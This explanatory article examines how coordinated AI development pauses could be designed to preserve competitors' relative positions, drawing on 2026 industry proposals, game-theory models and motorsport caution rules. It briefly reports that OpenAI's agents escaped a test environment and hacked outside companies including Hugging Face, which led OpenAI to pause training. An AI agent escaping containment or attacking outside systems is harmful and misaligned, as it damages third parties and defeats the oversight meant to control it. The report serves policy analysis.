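# Designing coordinated AI development pauses that preserve competitors' relative positions

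## What is a pause that preserves competitors' positions?

A coordinated AI pause is a temporary halt to specified AI development work that competing developers observe at the same time and under the same rules. It preserves competitors' positions if the participating companies and countries have the same relative standing when it ends as when it began. During 2026, proposals for such a pause, and for gentler limits on the speed of AI progress, spread from campaign groups to the leading AI companies. That September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly backed a slower pace. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival, so the terms of a shared slowdown matter a great deal.

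### Terms

Developers train an AI model by running very large quantities of data through specialised chips until the model performs well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models, and training at the largest scale costs so much that few companies attempt it. Frontier developers are the companies building the most capable models of their time. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reports that OpenAI, Meta and regulators were using "frontier AI" to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology. In 2026 the American frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI.

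A pause halts specified work for a time, while pacing limits how fast AI capabilities advance and may not halt anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Withholding a finished product is neither a pause nor pacing. Earlier in 2026, access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models stopped for several weeks under export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). These measures did not in themselves stop either company from training its next model.

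Most of the recent proposals address the hazard of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. People use the phrase in two different ways. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and say "we are not there yet". Amodei, writing three months later, applies it to the whole process by which AI speeds up AI research, and says this is starting to happen across the industry. A rule against recursive self-improvement would take effect at very different times depending on which meaning its drafters intended.

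A competitor's relative position is its rank among its rivals and how far ahead or behind them it is. A pause can preserve rank while changing the size of the lead. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and both stop training for three months. If nothing else changes, the leader is still six months ahead when they resume. But if the second developer spends those months installing chips and preparing its next training run, it might close half the gap soon after the restart. The leader would still be first, but only by three months, and would probably be less willing to agree to another pause.

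### The design problem

Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". They also discuss the temptation to cheat. A pause therefore needs a neutral authority to call it, defined criteria for the hazard, and rules against exploiting the pause.

Somebody has to declare that the pause has begun, and a competitor is badly placed to do it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this point about Amodei, whose company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when the essay appeared. A leader can benefit from freezing the race while it is ahead, and a company that has fallen behind can benefit from time to catch up. Any competitor's call for a pause, even a sincere one, therefore invites the suspicion that it is self-serving.

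The authority also needs a trigger, a defined event or measurement that starts a pause. Most early proposals lacked one. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, notes that the first calls for a moratorium were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. Experts seemed ready for such a link. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the proposal, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Most of the work of designing a trigger still remains, because "sufficiently" does not specify which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

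A developer could exploit a pause by continuing to train in secret, by following the rules while shifting its effort to work they don't cover, or by lobbying for the pause to fall on the date that hurts a rival most. Favaro and Clark focus on secret training. They argue that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while the others stop "could inherit the lead". The three parts also affect one another. A vague trigger leaves the authority more discretion, and competitors will lobby over how it uses that discretion.

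### How the idea reached its present form

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which has gathered 31,810 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, the pause would apply only to the training of larger models, and other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

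The letter lacked a trigger. It used one existing model as the threshold, called for the pause to begin immediately and set a minimum length in calendar time, so nobody would have had to show that a particular hazard had appeared or passed.

The labs did not stop, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in 2025. In September 2023 the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios that a forthcoming British summit on AI safety was now the best hope of slowing things down. On the letter's first anniversary, the organisers headed their newsletter *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because the models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and researchers would have learned little from them in the extra months. He ran one of the labs that the letter addressed, so he is hardly a neutral judge. His argument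 still matters for designing a pause, because the value of a pause depends on what people can do with it, and that changes with the models available to study.

Anthropic had its own pause rule, a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

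The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on the effects of AI, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. Anthropic had by then given up its promise to pause alone, and was now asking for the means to pause jointly with other labs. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. They also reported that the length of task AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. They conceded that counts of code overstate the gain in productivity, and that people still choose research goals better than Claude does. They thought a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which lab was ahead. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to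 verify that the others had stopped. If the systems for verifying this existed, they expected that Anthropic would slow or pause when other frontier developers verifiably did.

Some of the press misread this as a plea to stop now. The reception was also suspicious. Nolan noted that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its stock-market listing only the week before. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) treated the piece as a more rational-sounding version of the 2023 letter, and pointed out that after three years of growing AI use, humanity had survived and American unemployment was 4.3%. That is a fair complaint about the forecasts of 2023, but it has less force against a pause with a trigger, which would not start unless the hazard appeared.

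On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies including Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The count soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said that competitive pressure would keep any company or country from slowing down by itself. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Support varied by company, with signatories making up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

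The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected objections raised the same day. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the chief executives among the signatories "could just stop". Others saw large companies trying to keep newer competitors out. Catalini's and Sinofsky's objections conflict, because if a company that slows down alone merely lets someone else win the race, its refusal to do so doesn't show that it is insincere.

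State politicians were the next to press. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety declared, in a statement carried by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe. Eight days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a plan in three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, who check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
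2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarised the third step as a series of increasingly difficult agreements. The easiest would ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. This comparison is the essay's clearest statement of the idea that rivals can slow down together and keep their relative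 positions. But Amodei also argued that if the democracies act by themselves and their companies slow by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead.

Three other CEOs replied to the essay within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had signed the 2023 letter but had not joined the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it went up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early in the afternoon that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in the evening but said the details needed work. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, and that it already wrote explicit safety cases, meaning reasoned arguments that a step is safe, before training runs that it expected to raise capability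 significantly (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). This commitment covers OpenAI's own conduct but does not specify how much it will slow down, which a rival would want to know before deciding whether to match it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show that the calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulations that favour them.

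### Who wants a halt, a slower rate, or only the option

Agreement in September sounded broader than it was, because "slowing AI" covers at least three demands.

Some people want to halt advanced AI development. A Future of Life Institute statement published in September 2025, which now has 134,015 signatures, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

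Amodei and Altman both want a slower rate of AI development, and both say that pacing does not mean stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is slightly at odds with the Anthropic Institute's wish, five months earlier, for the option of a temporary pause. Perhaps Amodei meant a general stop and Favaro and Clark meant a bounded one, but the company has used "pause" both for something it wants available and for something it rejects.

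The July statement asks only for the option to slow down. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed it while saying he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, and argued that it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it. The wording allowed people who disagree about nearly everything else to sign. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI signatory, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of the AI race, found the text too soft about the danger of extinction. thezvi replied that the soft wording was necessary to get the signatures. That seems right as an account of how the coalition formed, but it also means that the signatures are poor evidence of support for any particular pause.

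These demands require different mechanisms. A halt requires a list of forbidden work. A slower rate requires an accepted measure of how fast capabilities are advancing, which is harder to write into a rule. People who want only the option to halt or slow down can postpone choosing between the two, but they need a way to verify compliance before anyone else does, because the option is worthless if nobody can check whether a rival has used it.

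### The motorsport comparison

For decades, motor racing officials have declared caution periods when a crash or debris makes the track dangerous. All cars must then slow down. They may have to follow a safety car, an official car that nobody may overtake, or each driver may have to keep to a set slow pace under a virtual safety car, so that the gaps between cars stay roughly constant. In August 2026 Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull at the AI frontier to a yellow flag in Formula 1, and remarked that all drivers comply to protect the integrity of the race and so that no one gets killed. The metaphor is reasonable, but it does not by itself show that caution rules would work for AI companies, whose progress is mostly hidden from officials and from one another. Making that case requires examining who may call a caution, how it affects the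 order of the cars and the gaps between them, and what teams have done to benefit from it.

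## Why would a competitor accept a shared slowdown but refuse a lone one?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is hard if each company would rather slow down with the others than race them. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has two standard answers, and they require different kinds of agreement.

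### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. A's score comes first in each cell. In a prisoner's dilemma, they might look like this:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

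If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed.

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. To turn the first table into a stag hunt, it is enough to change the score for racing against a rival that has slowed, from 5 to 3:

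| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B. If both slow, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both race. A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A slows only if p is above two thirds.

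Reliable evidence that B has stopped is enough to make A stop in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where A gains by racing even when it knows B has stopped. In that case, the agreement also needs either a penalty for cheating, worth more than 1 point here, or a long relationship in which a cheater loses future cooperation. If regulators mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, they may set up inspections without penalties, and the agreement will probably fail.

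Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a developer would rather race while its rival stops or stop alongside it. Hassabis and Amodei's statements at Davos point to a stag hunt, but they are weak evidence, since a chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also want rivals to believe the game is a stag hunt.

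*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds. It identifies the dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The paper argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest because it increases the risks, may bring smaller rewards than it appears to offer, and makes opponents more likely to race.

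### How danger changes the game

Whether a developer would accept a shared slowdown may depend on how dangerous the technology has become. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm continues regardless of what its rival does when the risk is low relative to the profits from continuing, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Two AI developers could therefore start out unwilling to stop even if the other did, then face a coordination problem as their models become more dangerous. If a pause started too early, its members would want to break it.

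Fudenberg and Koh then relax the assumption that firms see each other stop immediately. If firms detect a stop slowly enough, both may race forever, because neither can count on a timely response to its own stop. They also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing only its own) ends in disaster. But at middling levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

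Some earlier work on AI competition, including that of Askell and colleagues in 2019, did without a formal model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build one that is closer to pacing, because firms can slow down, pause and restart. Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how much disaster risk reduces the value of racing:

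- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms starting level cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can be equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can be an equilibrium but constant racing cannot.

One of their examples has g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival would then match its pace, the leader does better by slowing. But if the rival would keep racing, the leader scores 0.3396 by slowing and 0.3448 by racing, so it races.

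In the model's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up, so the leader has to give up its entire lead to get cooperation. Companies that restrained themselves without an outside rule might end up safe and level, but a leader would much prefer to be safe and ahead. A rule that held the gap constant would let the leader cooperate without losing its lead.

Hidden progress also makes cooperation harder. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building an AI model and deploying it, a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough.

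*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This is easiest to believe if each player thinks its own restraint would barely change the odds of catastrophe, because it then has little reason to wait. Much of the disagreement between the two models may be about how much one competitor reduces the danger by stopping. A pause that covers every serious competitor would reduce it much more than a lone one.

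### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

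A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this scoring assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it won, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

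Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everybody knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
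| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages show the direction of the effects and are not forecasts. Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case the winner of a crowded race is likely to be very capable, and a very capable team has less need to take risks.

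In the model, caution by one team also achieves little, because only the winner's safety level matters. A team that takes more precautions than its rivals may lose to one that takes fewer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust or merging, and could then agree to be safer than they would be if they were competing.

Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. But teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other's restraint, so they have no use for evidence that a rival has slowed down. Companies in a pause do need that evidence, so the result does not necessarily count against inspections or contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes pacing harder. Inspectors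 could perhaps confirm that training has stopped without telling competitors how close the race is, though any rule that preserves the size of a lead requires somebody to measure it.

### When is joining worth it?

The incentives fit into one inequality. Let V be the value to a developer of finishing ahead, and L its loss if a disaster happens. Without a pause it has a chance q₀ of finishing ahead and faces a probability p₀ of disaster, so it expects q₀V − p₀L. With a pause the probabilities become q₁ and p₁, and it also pays a cost of delay C, so it expects q₁V − p₁L − C. Joining is better if:

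(p₀ − p₁)L > C + (q₀ − q₁)V

A developer gains from slowing down only if the expected loss it avoids exceeds its losses from delay plus the drop in its chance of finishing ahead multiplied by the value of winning. This is a simplification, because it treats winning and disaster as separate and ignores the value of finishing a close second.

A lone pause barely reduces the probability of disaster, because rivals continue, and it greatly reduces the developer's chance of winning. A shared pause reduces the danger more and weakens the developer's position less.

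Suppose that finishing ahead is worth 100 units to a developer and that a disaster would lose it 200. A lone pause reduces the probability of disaster from 10% to 9.5%, and a shared one reduces it to 6%. The leader's chance of winning is 60% without a pause, 45% if it pauses alone, and 54% if a shared pause lets the follower catch up somewhat. The follower's chance is 20% without a pause, 12% if it pauses alone, and 25% if it can use a shared pause to catch up. The leader also loses 3 units from the delay itself. The follower loses 9 because it has little revenue and is spending its investors' money.

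| Illustration | Loss avoided | Cost of delay | Cost in position | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, alone | 1 | 3 | 15 | No |
| Leader, shared, follower catches up | 8 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Leader, shared, positions preserved | 8 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Follower, alone | 1 | 9 | 8 | No |
| Follower, shared, follower catches up | 8 | 9 | −5 | Yes |
| Follower, shared, positions preserved | 8 | 9 | 0 | No |

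The leader accepts only the pause that preserves positions, and the follower accepts only the one that lets it catch up. I chose the numbers to produce this conflict, but it could easily happen in practice.

 Other figures would bring the two together, so a negotiator would need to know each company's costs before settling the terms.

Preserving positions removes only the last cost in the inequality. Both developers still pay for salaries and idle chips and wait longer for revenue from their next model. In the illustration, the follower would join only if its delay cost fell by slightly more than 1 unit. Shortening the pause would reduce that cost but could also reduce the safety benefit.

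A government applying the same test would count a slowdown's harms to people outside the companies, such as delayed medical advances. It might also worry about the stock market, roughly 40% of which is tied to the AI narrative, according to Axios. But the public would also lose much more in a disaster than a company would, which favors slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

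Beliefs about risk can outweigh all of this. If the leader thinks a shared pause would reduce the probability of disaster from 1% to 0.6%, its expected loss falls by only 0.8 units, and it would refuse even with its position fully protected.

### What companies have promised and done

In February, Anthropic dropped the pause promise it had made in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks published in 2023. The promise covered both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The replacement policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

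This expands on Jared Kaplan's argument that stopping while competitors continued would help nobody. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had forced it to choose.

In its place, an appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

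- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does.
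- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises cover cases where Anthropic would lose little ground by delaying, because it is either well ahead or surrounded by careful rivals. They leave out a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that worries people most and may also be the usual one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also judges for itself which case applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Version 3.4 of the policy, dated 8 July, still listed an appendix on competitors.

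A clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works in the opposite direction. The company may relax its safeguards in a given area if another frontier developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The conditions limit how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards in response to a rival, but a careless rival could still lower the standard at a more careful company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August.

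Both companies have nevertheless slowed down alone. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the breach and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had not said at that point when it would resume its largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the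 model behaves as intended).

These cases show that a company can sometimes slow down alone, which is consistent with the inequality. A company whose own agents have just broken into other firms can avoid a good deal of expected loss by stopping, whatever its rivals do, because its own agents would cause the next accident. A lone pause is much less attractive when the danger comes from the whole field.

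### Conditional commitments

A developer can promise to stop only if enough others stop, which removes the risk of stopping alone. In both of the games above, a developer that promises this gets 4 if its rival does too, and 2 if the rival refuses and both race. A developer that refuses to promise gets 2 either way. Promising is therefore never worse than refusing, if each side can verify what the other does and the promises are binding. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer could still raise its score from 4 to 5 by secretly restarting.

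When there are more than two competitors, a promise to pause if others do must state how many others have to join. If it requires all of them, one refusal blocks the pause, but if it requires only a few, the companies that stay out can gain on those that stop. Anthropic made a loose promise of this kind in June, when it said it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, but it gave no number or date.

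Researchers could make such a promise without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a pledge to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab sign. The post leaves N and K open and provisionally lists the labs as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish running totals for each lab under disguised names, and would keep signatories' names confidential unless the pledge took effect.

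The post is a request for feedback, and its author was not in a position to run the scheme. The plan is to start by surveying lab employees on whether any version would attract them. Organisers would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do so. Signatories could lose their jobs, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. Signatories in the United States on H-1B visas would have 60 days after losing their jobs to find a new sponsor.

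The proposed threshold would also affect the labs unequally. If 50 people walked out of every lab, a team of 200 would lose 25% of its researchers, while a team of 1,000 would lose 5%. A threshold set as a share of each lab's research staff would preserve relative positions better. One commenter raised a more basic doubt, that progress may depend more on computing resources than on researchers. The author replied that labs still need their researchers, but agreed that time may be running out for them to have a major effect.

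### Could the companies simply stop?

Steven Sinofsky complains that the chief executives "could just stop", and OpenAI's halted training run shows that they can. The companies reply that any one of them stopping alone would lose its position without making the world much safer. That is a good argument if rivals are close behind and would carry on. But it is also convenient, because each company makes its own estimates of the danger, its lead and its rivals' intentions, and outsiders can check very little of this. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, so its refusal to stop now rests partly on its own optimism.

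Amodei argues that a company can start a "Race to the Top", in which its responsible practices attract recruits and rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. If this also works for slowing down, a lone pause might lead rivals to pause too. But a hiring advantage can more easily make up for publishing safety research than for giving up months of training. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company, which has the most to lose in relative position.

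Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a more careful case for stopping first in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Because the pause is reversible, the side that pauses risks only what rivals gain before the talks succeed or fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a leader that slows first does well if its rival will also slow down after catching up, but loses out if the rival will keep racing. Lifland's plan assumes that learning the rival's intentions is worth the ground lost in the meantime, which depends on how quickly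 those intentions become clear.

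## How do motorsport caution rules slow a race and keep the order?

After a wreck, an official orders the whole field to slow at once, and electronic timing shows who has obeyed, so drivers don't have to guess whether their rivals will slow down. The FIA, motorsport's international governing body, writes these rules for Formula One and for the World Endurance Championship (WEC), whose best-known race is the 24 Hours of Le Mans. NASCAR, which runs the main American stock car series, writes its own. All these rules keep the cars in roughly the same order, but they treat the gaps between cars very differently.

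### From hazard to restart

Marshals stationed around the track usually respond first, by waving yellow flags. FIA WEC's *2026 24 Hours of Le Mans Appendix Briefing Notes* (2026) requires a driver who sees one waved yellow flag to slow down and not overtake. Two waved flags mean that people or vehicles may be on the track, and the driver must be ready to stop. Each flag covers only the stretch of track beyond it. Only the race director, the official in charge of the race, can decide to slow the entire field.

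The Formula One sporting regulations that the FIA (2026) issued on 25 June give the race director three measures. The virtual safety car is used when a stretch of track needs double yellow flags and people "may be in danger". The safety car is used when there is "immediate physical danger" on or near the track. If neither is enough, the race director can suspend the race with red flags. No measurable threshold separates these levels, so one person has to judge which to use, often within seconds.

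When a virtual safety car begins, all teams get a message and light panels around the track show "VSC". The standard control unit in every car then sets a minimum time for each sector, the stretch between two panels. Drivers must be above this minimum time at least once in every sector and again when the panels turn green. They may not drive unnecessarily slowly, and they may not overtake except in a few cases, such as when the car ahead has an obvious problem. They may enter the pits only to change tyres. When the danger has passed, the teams get a second message, and the panels turn green between 10 and 15 seconds later. The varying delay presumably makes it harder for drivers to speed up too early.

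A safety car takes longer to organise. It joins the track regardless of where the leader is, and the drivers, still held to minimum times at first, catch up and queue behind it no more than ten car lengths apart. When the safety car shows a green light, any cars between it and the leader pass it and drive round to the back of the queue. The race director can also let lapped cars, those at least a lap behind the leader, do the same. To restart the race, the safety car switches off its orange lights and leaves the track at the end of that lap. The leader sets the pace once the lights go out, and nobody may overtake before the finish line.

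Laps under either procedure count towards the race distance, so a long caution period uses up laps in which a chaser could have attacked.

### What happens to a 20-second lead

Suppose two Formula One cars average 60 metres per second at racing speed, or 216 km/h, and the leader is 20 seconds ahead. The lead is then 1,200 metres. (The speeds and pit-stop times in this example are illustrative.)

Under a virtual safety car, both drivers slow to 60% of racing speed, or 36 metres per second. They are still 1,200 metres apart, but the chaser now needs 33 seconds to cover that distance. When both accelerate again at the same moment, the lead returns to 20 seconds.

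Under a safety car, the leader has to slow to the safety car's pace while the chaser is still catching up. If the leader was 20 seconds ahead and the chaser closes to ten car lengths, the gap is then about 55 metres, or 0.9 seconds at racing speed. The leader is still first but has lost 19 of the 20 seconds without making a mistake.

Pit stops complicate both cases. A stop costs a driver whatever ground rivals gain in the meantime, and slow rivals gain less. Let T be the time a car spends between the pit entry and the pit exit, including the tyre change, and let t be the time it would take to drive the same stretch of track at racing speed. If rivals are running at a fraction k of racing speed, the cost of the stop, in seconds of racing time, is:

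kT − t

With T at 25 seconds and t at 5, a driver who stops while rivals are racing (k = 1) loses 20 seconds. Under the virtual safety car (k = 0.6), the loss is 0.6 × 25 − 5, or 10 seconds. A leader who is 20 seconds ahead of the chaser would rejoin level after stopping during normal racing, but 10 seconds ahead after stopping under the virtual safety car.

The time saving only helps drivers who can reach the pits before the virtual safety car ends. Suppose the leader is 20 seconds ahead, both drivers need one more stop, and the virtual safety car begins just after the leader has passed the pit entry and ends before the leader comes round again. The chaser stops during it, loses 10 seconds, and falls 30 behind. The leader stops later, loses the full 20 seconds, and is left with half the original lead, even though every driver slowed by the same proportion.

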